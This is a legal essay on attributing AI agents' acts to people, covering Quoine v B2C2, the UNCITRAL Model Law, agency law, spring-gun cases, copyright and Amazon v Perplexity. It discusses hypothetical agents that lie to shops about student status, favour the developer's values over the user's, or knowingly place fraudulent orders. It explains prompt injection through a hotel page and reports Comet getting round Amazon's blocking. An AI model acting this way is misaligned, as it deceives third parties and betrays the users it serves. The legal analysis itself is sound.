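The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, says that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal. A comment on section 1.04 classes programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction. This fits the definition of agency, which requires the agent to agree, because a program has no legal capacity to do so.

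The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, takes the same view of contracts. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with a program by taking an action they are free to refuse, if they have reason to know that the action will complete the deal. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary counts what a person's program does as the person's act. The statute calls such programs "electronic agents", although the commentary describes them as tools. The commentary also says that programs might come to learn from experience and change their own instructions, in which case courts can adapt the definition.

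English judges had reached similar results without a statute. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two of their cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In 1971 Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. In 2007 the High Court in London applied this reasoning to software that issued insurance policies on criteria the insurers had set beforehand. A policy bound the insurer even while the insurer did not know it existed.

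If a program is only an instrument, it has no authority to exceed. A buyer whose software pays $950 for a laptop despite a $900 limit has therefore bought it, and can avoid the contract only through a general defence, such as mistake. A buyer who had sent a human assistant with the same limit might not be bound, if nothing the buyer did had suggested that the assistant could spend more. Disputes about programs therefore tend to be decided under the law of mistake, which depends on what people knew, and in *Quoine* nobody knew about the trades until the next morning.

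### Thirteen trades in the middle of the night

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. A pricing program set Quoine's offers by copying prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The program sent no warning because its alerts were off.

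Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software used a nearly empty list of offers to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether, Yu Tomita and a firm called Pulsar, might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was also running unattended. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed the software almost alone. He had foreseen that the list of offers might be empty, which would leave the program without a starting price and make it stall, so he had programmed it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each in that case. Thirteen trades went through at 10 bitcoin or very slightly less, about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about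 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The exchange sold about 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf, though Pulsar owned only about 13.5.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing a term in the exchange's conditions that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, can allow cancellation if the other side only ought to have known, provided it also behaved unconscionably.

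Four of the five judges held, in B2C2's favour, that the trades were valid contracts because the parties had chosen to deal through programs and to accept what the programs did within their programmed limits. Quoine wanted the court to consider what the two sides would have known and agreed if they had met on the floor of an exchange. The majority called this "wholly artificial", since the parties had arranged to trade without meeting, and held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's.

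The relevant period for Boonen's knowledge ran from the writing of the program to the making of the contract. If he had learned on 18 April that the exchange was broken, and had left his software running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted against B2C2. On the morning of 20 April he sent an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", but what he realised then did not count because the contract had already been made.

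The majority considered whether Boonen had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. He did not need to have foreseen this particular mistake. The trial judge had found neither that knowledge nor that intention. Boonen had cut the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10 for reasons the judge accepted as legitimate, mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a sale at that price unlikely, and had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

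The majority also doubted that Pulsar and Tomita had been mistaken about a term of the contract. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances. The judges compared an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought oats after seeing a sample and then refused them because they were new. His belief that they were old could not release him from the contract unless their age was one of its terms.

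### Why the rule needs a deterministic program

B2C2's software was deterministic, and the majority's rule depends on this. Such a program does what its programmer set it to do, so a court can trace an order it placed back to somebody's decision. In this case, that decision was the choice of a number in the code, and the man who chose it could explain his reasons in court.

If an AI agent had offered the ether at 10 bitcoin, perhaps no one would have chosen that price. It would also be unclear who counted as the programmer. The engineers who trained the model might never have heard of the exchange, and whoever configured it for B2C2 might have instructed it only to always keep an offer open. The majority confined its rule to deterministic algorithms, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

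The rule would still cover a trader who tells an AI agent to look for other people's pricing errors, or who notices the agent exploiting them and leaves it running, because both plainly intend to exploit the errors. The difficult case is an agent that starts exploiting errors without anyone asking it to or noticing. On the majority's approach, its owner might keep the profit because no human had the guilty knowledge.

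Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had raised a version of this worry about the trial judgment in 2019. They argued that someone who doesn't know that a contract has been made cannot know that the other side is mistaken, so anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the doctrine. They also thought it unrealistic to credit a past programmer with knowledge of a future mistake. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer noticed the same mismatch in timing and suggested that a court could rely on the programmer's earlier state of mind unless someone had since changed the code in a way inconsistent with it.

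The majority replied to these critics that the programmer need only have known of a *type* of mistake, and need not have foreseen the specific one. The test is still very hard to meet. If a programmer can think of one honest reason why somebody might pay the price, it isn't true that only a mistaken party would accept it, even if a mistake is by far the most likely explanation.

Lord Mance, who dissented, made much the same complaint. He agreed that the common law of mistake did not cover the case, but would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader on that exchange who knew what was happening could have thought the trades resulted from anything other than a gross error. If a seller quotes a price per pound and means per piece, a buyer who knows the market sees the mistake at once. Lord Mance objected that the majority left out these market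 circumstances merely because the parties had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". Boonen had testified that he first considered an error in the exchange's system or his own, found none, and then thought that something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Lord Mance replied that Boonen could not have thought this for more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that it had not.

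The majority had answered that the parties could have bargained for a right to review trades and chose not to. Lord Mance replied that people could also write contract terms about misrepresentation and duress, yet the law protects them even if they haven't. He seems right about that. His test is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high, but much harder to apply to one 30% too high, which a sudden rush of buyers might explain. Cancelling automated trades can also affect outsiders. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin, across nine exchanges, before Quoine reversed the trades. Lord Mance would have let a court refuse to cancel a trade if doing so would harm an innocent buyer.

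An advantage of his approach is that a court could apply it unchanged to an AI agent, because it does not depend on what a programmer was thinking.

### The UN model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. Kerstin Kern, a trade law researcher, argues in *From Code to Consent* that it was needed because UNCITRAL's earlier texts did not adequately address the autonomy of AI. The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Article 5 prevents anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because no human reviewed what the system did.

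Article 7 attributes the system's actions to a person, using any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to UNCITRAL's guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the nature and purpose of the contract, and the usual practice in the trade or between the parties. The person need not have known about the individual steps the system took. They also need not operate the system, since many businesses use software that another company runs.

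Under the same article, an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. Suppose again that an AI agent gets a laptop for $880 by falsely telling the shop that the buyer is a student. The Model Law applies to statements made while negotiating a contract, so the lie would probably be attributable to the buyer along with the order. The buyer would not recognise the lie as a way of doing what they asked, so by that standard it was not the buyer's act, but a shop that gave the discount has little reason to care about that distinction.

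Article 8, which countries may leave out, protects users of automated systems mainly from errors that are obvious to the other party. That party cannot rely on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If an AI agent agrees to pay $9,000 for a $900 laptop, the shop can hardly believe that the customer wanted this. If the agent agrees to pay $950 despite a $900 limit that the shop cannot see, the customer has to pay.

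It is harder to say whether article 8 would have helped Quoine's customers. They could not reasonably have expected to buy ether at 250 times its price, and a person watching at B2C2 would have realised this at once. But nobody was watching, and the guide does not settle whether a "reasonable person in the same situation" is assumed to be watching the screen. The parties' agreement also overrides article 8, and B2C2 could have cited the term that made filled orders irreversible.

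Users may also find it harder to claim surprise as the behavior of AI agents becomes better known. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a deployer can't escape a negligence claim by saying the particular act was unpredictable. The same argument could weaken article 8, but less severely, because UNCITRAL's guide focuses on whether the user could have expected the particular action. Someone can know that AI agents sometimes do strange things without expecting this one to pay $9,000 for a laptop.

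The drafters considered a separate rule on the user's state of mind, which would have addressed the problem in *Quoine* directly. One suggestion was that the system's design and the circumstances in which a person deployed it could show that person's intention or knowledge. The drafters left the rule out because national laws require so many different kinds of knowledge and intention, and they trusted judges to identify the relevant factors in each case. A country could therefore adopt the whole Model Law and still have to choose between the majority's approach in *Quoine* and Lord Mance's.

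### Laws and contract terms since 2024

Governments have begun to legislate on automated contracts, though not always from the 2024 text. Mauritius amended its Electronic Transactions Act in May 2026, and one purpose given in the Government Gazette of Mauritius' *ETA Act 2026* (2026) is to recognise contracts formed through "automated message systems", a term from a 2005 UN convention. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting, according to the law journal CILJ. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes the law as intended to make UNCITRAL's newer model laws easier to adopt.

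Businesses do not have to wait for legislation, because they can write similar rules into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, drafted terms for this purpose in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the draft, which dates from May 2026. Its basic term makes each business bear the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can then add an exception for "unexpected outcomes", and the draft offers them a choice of definitions:

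| What makes an outcome unexpected | An order that would qualify |
|---|---|
| It falls outside the uses or limits stated in the contract | The contract covers office supplies, and the system orders a van |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the system and its purpose | The system orders ten years' supply of paper |
| It departs from the limits or goals that the user set in accordance with the contract | The user set a ceiling of $5,000, and the system spends $6,000 |

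The last definition comes closest to actual authority. It could be hard on a seller who cannot see the user's settings, although another term in the draft requires the settings to match any limits the contract states.

The parties also have to choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. In one version, the user is not bound. Another requires the user to object promptly, and silence makes the order binding. A more cautious version lets the user object that the action was unreasonable to expect, but the order loses its effect only if both sides agree. A fourth lets the user accept or reject the order, with prompt notice either way. This resembles *ratification* in agency law, where a principal adopts a deal that an agent had no authority to make. It also lets the user accept an accidental order if prices have since risen and reject it if they have fallen, so the seller has reason to insist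 that "promptly" means within hours.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner concede that "unexpected outcome" has no common legal definition. Their draft leaves it uncertain what an AI agent's user is answerable for, but it lets two businesses settle the question between themselves in advance.

### Treating AI agents like legal agents

The draft terms borrow quite a lot from agency law, which raises the question of whether courts should apply agency law itself to AI agents. Unlike the instrument view, it would give courts a way to deal with overreach. A buyer who had set a limit would not be bound beyond it unless they had given the seller reason to think the agent could go further. Implied authority could similarly protect buyers when a purchase breaks no stated limit, as with the eggs for $31.43.

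Riedl and Desai do not go this far. They warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent, but think agency law can guide developers now and may guide courts later. They want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they are acting for.

One of their examples shows that the instrument view overlooks the duty of loyalty. A user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $500, and the agent finds two sellers with identical ones. It picks the more expensive one because that seller has promised to work to end animal cruelty, which fits the values the developer trained into the model. No one has paid a bribe, and the user has a phonograph within the budget. But a human agent who spent the principal's money on their own moral preferences would have breached the duty of loyalty. If the AI agent is only an instrument, the purchase stands and the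 seller has done nothing wrong. The user can complain only about the developer or the company that supplied the agent, and the Model Law leaves that relationship to other law.

Disclosure matters to the other party to a contract. Riedl and Desai mention bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant may want to refuse these bots but accept a regular customer's AI agent, which it can do only if it can tell them apart. Whether a business has to let a customer's software in at all is a separate dispute, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over it.

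Agency law is difficult to apply in full mainly because it relies on an agent who can pay. If a court released the buyer from the $950 purchase because the software had exceeded its authority, the seller could not claim against the program as it could against a human agent. The seller would bear the loss, even though it may have had no way to discover the limit on the software's authority. The card company can already produce a similar result without a court ruling. Riedl and Desai note that it can often reverse a payment if the buyer believes the agent exceeded its authority.

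A company could take the place of the missing agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which an American court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. As a company, the supplier can accept duties and pay damages. Making suppliers liable for disloyal software would apply the most useful part of agency law without pretending that the software had agreed to anything.

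Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical standards can show that someone gave an AI agent access to a system, but not what legal authority the agent acted under or who is responsible for it. They call this the "legal attribution gap". To close it, they propose an official registry in which every AI system is a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check each action against the AI system's legal limits as it happened, and the responsible person could revoke the system's authority.

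The gap seems narrower in contract law than Blycha and colleagues suggest. UETA and the Model Law both attribute a program's acts to a person, and a court that knows who used the system can usually apply them. The practical problem is finding that person, especially when several companies' agents have dealt with each other and each company's records cover only part of what happened. A registry would help, and so would limits that a seller could check before accepting an order, which signed payment mandates are meant to allow. Neither requires the software to be anyone's legal agent. Blycha and colleagues still list testing their system in practice among the open questions.

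For now, the instrument view is the better starting point because it always gives the other party someone to hold to the contract. It works less well between users and the companies that supply their software, where duties modelled on loyalty would do more good.

### Contracts that nobody decided to make

A finding that a party made a contract can reveal little about whether it authored the act, as Pulsar's side of the *Quoine* trades shows. Nobody at Pulsar wrote the program that bought the ether. The exchange's software determined when to buy and accepted whatever price was available, and the exchange's rules did not provide for any warning. One of Pulsar's founders testified that the firm had never contemplated trades at such prices. Pulsar had agreed to trade with borrowed money on an exchange that could close its positions automatically, and it is hard to find anything else that would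 make the purchase its own act. The Singapore Court of Appeal nevertheless treated Pulsar as a party to the contracts. Lord Mance wondered whether Quoine had even apparent authority to sell bitcoin that Pulsar did not own, but the parties had not argued the point.

Contract law treats people much the same way when no machine is involved. Judges generally look at what someone's words and conduct would reasonably convey, not at what the person privately meant. A seller who writes the wrong price by accident may have to honour it if the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. The rule protects the buyer's reliance, and it would be odd to infer from it that the seller had decided on that price.

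The contract may not determine who finally bears the loss, since the majority left open the possibility that Pulsar and Tomita could recover their losses from Quoine, which had started the trouble by forgetting an update. The factors in UNCITRAL's guide are also mixed as evidence of authorship. Control over a system's settings has some bearing on it, but benefiting from the system is a weaker sign, because people often benefit from things they did not do.

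The law of mistake, at least as the majority applied it, comes closer to the question of authorship, because the judges had to find out what a particular person had decided, when, and with what knowledge. Their findings suggest that Boonen was the author of the price, since he chose it for an empty market and his program offered it in those conditions. But he did not decide to sell anything to Pulsar on 19 April. If B2C2 had used an AI agent that set its own prices, there might have been no human decision about the price either, and the sale could still have been binding.

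## Court rulings on harm, computer access and creative works

Contract law can bind people to what a machine did because they chose to deal through machines. Someone injured by a machine has usually not agreed to anything, so a judge has to ask more directly whether the injury was a person's act. English and American judges faced this question in cases about guns long before computers existed.

### Guns that fire by themselves

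In the 1820s a man named Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took some, he installed a spring gun, which fires when someone touches a wire. He put up no warning because he wanted to catch the thief. A neighbour's peahen strayed into the garden, and a nineteen-year-old named Bird climbed the wall to fetch it. The gun wounded him badly. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) the court ordered Holbrook to pay damages, and Chief Justice Best called setting such a gun without notice "an inhuman act".

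The best-known American case is *Katko v Briney* (1971), from Iowa. Edward Briney and his wife Bertha owned an empty farmhouse that people kept breaking into. He tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height, but at his wife's suggestion he lowered it to hit an intruder's legs. Marvin Katko came looking for old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his right leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award. It endorsed the rule that landowners may not use a mechanical device to do what they could not lawfully do in person, and Briney could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars.

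Neither court needed much argument to show that the shot was the owner's act. Briney had never met Katko and was not there when the gun fired, but he had chosen the weapon, the trigger and the part of the body it would hit. The "as if present" rule deals with permission. It prevents people from using a machine to do what they would be forbidden to do in person.

The law does not always let people do by machine what they may do in person. In *People v Ceballos* (1974), a Californian had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage, and it hit an unarmed sixteen-year-old in the face. He argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home. The California Supreme Court rejected this on the facts, and also refused to allow such a defence in criminal law at all. The court reasoned that a person who is present may realise there is no need to shoot, whereas deadly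 mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion".

The rule works well when an AI agent's user wants something forbidden. A buyer who may not lie to a shop to get a student discount may not use software to tell the lie either. The rule helps much less if the buyer only asked for a cheap laptop and the agent generated the lie without being told to. Applying it there would mean treating everything the agent does as the buyer's act. The spring-gun cases don't support that, because Holbrook and Briney both intended their guns to shoot someone.

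It is also unclear how much the person imagined as "present" can see. If Briney had been sitting in the bedroom, he would have seen Katko looking for jars. The majority in *Quoine* refused to imagine the parties meeting face to face because they had agreed to trade through programs, but Katko had made no such agreement. An AI agent might detect some of what a person would notice. One guarding a garage could perhaps tell a teenager from an armed burglar, which would address part of the concern in *Ceballos*. The machine would still be making the decision, though, and the owner might have decided differently.

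### When somebody else steps in

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of intervening acts in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are about to die out, a second person, who is not working with the first, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second person, not the first, caused the forest fire. If an ordinary breeze had fanned the flames instead, the first person would have been responsible.

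The House of Lords applied this idea strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man who died was an adult who had made a free and informed choice.

An AI agent's choice of means is unlikely to count as an intervening act in this sense. Hart and Honoré were describing free human choices, and no court has yet treated software as capable of one. Even if a court did, the person with the petrol was pursuing their own purpose, whereas an agent that picks a shop is doing what its user sent it to do. For legal purposes, its choice resembles the wiring behind Davidson's light switch, as part of how the user's act takes effect.

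The user might still escape responsibility if the AI agent did something sufficiently bizarre. Hart and Honoré also thought that an extraordinary coincidence could break the causal chain, as when a falling tree kills someone whom an attacker has just knocked down. But someone who lights a fire can't claim to be surprised by wind, and users will likely find it harder to claim surprise as people learn what AI agents tend to do.

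Another person can intervene *through* an AI agent. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. In its example, a user asks a browser's AI to find the cheapest room at a hotel, and the hotel's page contains text saying that the user has changed their mind and would like a big suite. The model may follow the planted text because it receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text and doesn't reliably tell them apart. Whoever planted the text made a free and deliberate choice to exploit the situation, which is what Hart and Honoré required, so the suite is far more the hotel's doing than the guest's. If the guest had known that the browser was easy to fool, a court might still call the guest careless without treating the guest as the person who booked the suite.

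Under an older criminal law doctrine, someone who gets a young child or a deceived adult to carry out a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves. Lawyers call the child or deceived adult an *innocent agent*. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother had murdered the baby, just as if she had given the poison herself.

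The judges evidently thought that the mother's intention and the bottle were enough, although she had not planned on the five-year-old, which might trouble a philosopher worried about deviant causal chains. By the same reasoning, a fraudster who sends an AI agent to trick pensioners commits the fraud even if the agent invents the method. It makes little difference whether we call the software an innocent agent or a tool. If the nurse had recognised the laudanum and given it anyway, she would have been a murderer herself. An AI model may write in its reasoning that an order looks fraudulent and then place it, but nobody can convict the model, and it is hard to see why the fraudster should benefit from that.

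The doctrine requires someone to have a guilty mind. A buyer who honestly asks for a cheap laptop has none, so if the agent lies to the shop, the shop may have lost money to a deception without anyone having committed a crime. The buyer's position changes if they learn about the lies and send the agent out again.

### Who pressed the button?

Online services made the question harder, because a customer gives a command and a company's machine carries it out on the company's premises. American courts considered several versions of this problem in copyright cases. In *Religious Technology Center v Netcom* (1995), a critic of Scientology posted its texts to an internet discussion group, and computers belonging to Netcom, an internet provider, copied them automatically. The court held that Netcom had not directly infringed copyright, because direct infringement required "some element of volition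 or causation". It compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public uses. Netcom could still be liable for knowingly helping with the infringement.

Cablevision, a cable television company, let customers record programmes on its own servers instead of on a box at home. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. The court distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from commanding a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". An AI agent fits neither description well, because it is not an employee but does more than obey commands, since it may decide which programme to record.

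Aereo rented its subscribers tiny antennas. When a subscriber picked a television show, Aereo's system tuned one antenna for that subscriber alone, made a separate copy and streamed it a few seconds later. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held, six to three, that Aereo itself performed the shows, although under the reasoning in *Cablevision* the subscriber seemed to be doing everything. The majority relied on Aereo's close resemblance to the cable companies that Congress had wanted to cover when it amended the law in 1976. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought Aereo was more like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, because the subscribers chose what to watch.

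internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* tries to reconcile the rulings. Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a general-purpose system, it argues, whereas Aereo built its whole system to produce the very act that the copyright owners complained about. A company that does this can become the one who acted even if a customer pressed the button. That is a sensible principle, though it is tidier than what the majority in *Aereo* wrote, and the majority's comparison with cable companies doesn't extend easily to anything else.

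These judges were deciding who "copied" or "performed" a work under a copyright statute. The same button press can be attributed to different people depending on whether the question is who copied or who performed, so none of the rulings gives a general test of authorship. In *Cablevision*, nobody had sued the customers, so the court could say that they made the copies without anyone having to pay damages. It might have examined the customers' role more closely if they had been facing damages.

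### *Amazon v Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. An AI model there works out the next step and sends back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser exchanges messages with Amazon. Educated Guesswork explains that an agent that shares the user's passwords and cookies is "basically the user" to a website.

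Amazon wanted AI agents to identify themselves so that it could keep them out, but Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork points out that browsers often imitate each other, because sites may switch off features for a browser they don't recognise, and that Chrome's label mentions Mozilla and Safari. Perplexity seems to have done more than imitate another browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it within 24 hours.

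In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the order barred the Assistant from Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy data that Comet had collected.

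Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), where a rival network logged in to Facebook with users' consent. The appeals court held that the rival also needed Facebook's permission. Judge Chesney treated Perplexity as a visitor in its own right, so its customers' consent was not enough. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this reasoning to AI agents.

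The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction and heard the case in June. A wire report carried by Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung as saying that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy". He suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

On 4 August 2026 the three judges lifted the injunction. They first found that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, drawing on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group had filed with Mozilla and others. They then considered whether Perplexity accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as a tool. In the opinion, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges wrote that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is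 a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The panel also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were a hacker, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for shopping from their own accounts. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the panel still asked which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and gave the same answer. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It thought that if the Assistant made shopping worse, users would blame the Assistant they had chosen.

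Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the party that accessed Amazon, but doesn't settle whether that party was Perplexity or the shopper. The definition that the panel cited covers companies as well as individuals, so either could in principle access a computer through a tool. The panel chose between them largely by the route the messages took, which is at best indirect evidence of who asked for what. A hacker who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's computers also sends nothing directly to the bank, yet nobody would say that the laptop's owner broke in. Unlike that owner, Comet's users had asked for the shopping, which is the main reason the conclusion that they accessed Amazon is plausible.

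Amazon disputed this point when it asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. It argued that users may just say "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system will then choose Amazon, present the stored login details and click through the secured pages, so "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store". That seems right about some requests. Amazon also said that Perplexity had made all the decisions, which is less convincing, since nobody at Perplexity knew about the paper towels. The CFAA requires *intentional* access. If the user wanted towels from anywhere, and the company had no particular purchase in mind, it is hard to find anyone who intended to access Amazon on that occasion. Judge John Hinderaker had asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel's answer that the Assistant is a tool does not identify anyone who intended the access in such a case.

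### Whose errand was it?

The panel limited its ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It decided only what "access" means under the two hacking laws, on the evidence so far, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Because Perplexity was appealing a temporary order, the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win. They noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

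They also left open whether a company's control over an agent could amount to access in another case. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, thinks that case will come soon because AI agents increasingly run on their provider's computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. A user could give two agents the same instruction and count as the one who "accesses" the site with only one of them, for reasons the user cannot see. The law firm WSGR already advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit, which a company can do without giving its users any more say in what the agent does.

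Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. Courts would presume that an agent doing what its user asked has the user's right to access the website. The website could rebut this presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) defends a similar test for shared passwords, under which a borrower is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr compares the borrower to an employee who is given a man's house key to feed his pets, and who may enter the house for that purpose but not to look through the desk.

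This criterion tracks authorship more closely than the route of the messages does, because it depends on what the user asked for. Its weakness is that many errands serve two parties. If a shopping agent picks the more expensive of two offers because its supplier has a deal with the seller, the user's purchase also earns the supplier a commission. Wu's presumption would probably treat that as the user's errand, because the user requested the purchase. But the errand is also partly the supplier's, and the website's operator has no way of knowing that.

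If the users are the ones who access Amazon, they may also be legally responsible for that access. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue them. He also cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them run it. Goldman suspects that a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor once it helps enough, but says the line is "undefined and currently invisible".

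The full court refused on 10 September to rehear the case. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The ruling depended on what those servers did, so new evidence about them could change the outcome. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and people who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That wording implies that the customer is in breach, although Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed any customer's account for using Comet.

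According to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), the case was back before the district court by late November. For now, a company in the western United States probably does not commit hacking when its agent shops through a logged-in user's own browser, though courts elsewhere in the country are free to disagree. Websites can still rely on contracts and technical barriers. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat an agent that runs entirely on its provider's machines.

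### Owning the prompt but not the picture

Copyright law uses authorship in a different sense, to mean having created the particular words, shapes or sounds of a work. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of an AI system's output. The Office tried a long prompt for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image matched some of the instructions but not others. The system also filled in everything the prompt had left out, including the cat's colouring and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

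The Office took the same view when a person had revised the prompt many times. It compared revising a prompt to re-rolling dice, which gives a person more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. People can still own what they add themselves, such as a part of the image they drew or a creative arrangement of several images.

Someone can be the author of the prompting without being the author of the picture. Similarly, a gambler who throws a six has thrown the dice, and has to pay if the six loses, but did not choose the six. For most legal purposes the throw is what counts, but copyright is granted for the details. The person who typed the prompt did not choose the cat's expression, just as someone who asks an AI agent for a good laptop does not choose which one they get.

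Both rules can therefore disadvantage the same person. If someone asks an AI system for a picture of a famous cartoon character, the reasoning in *Cablevision* suggests that they may be the one who made an infringing copy, because they gave the command. They would still have no copyright in the picture.

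## Rules for signing and voting through another

For centuries, people have been able to claim a signature written by someone else, whereas someone who types a prompt for a picture of a cat cannot claim to have drawn the cat's expression. A signature shows that a person has adopted a document, so the shape of the letters hardly matters. Rules for signing and voting therefore tend to separate a decision from the act that carries it out. Some also specify how exact or how recent the decision must be.

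### Signing with another person's hand

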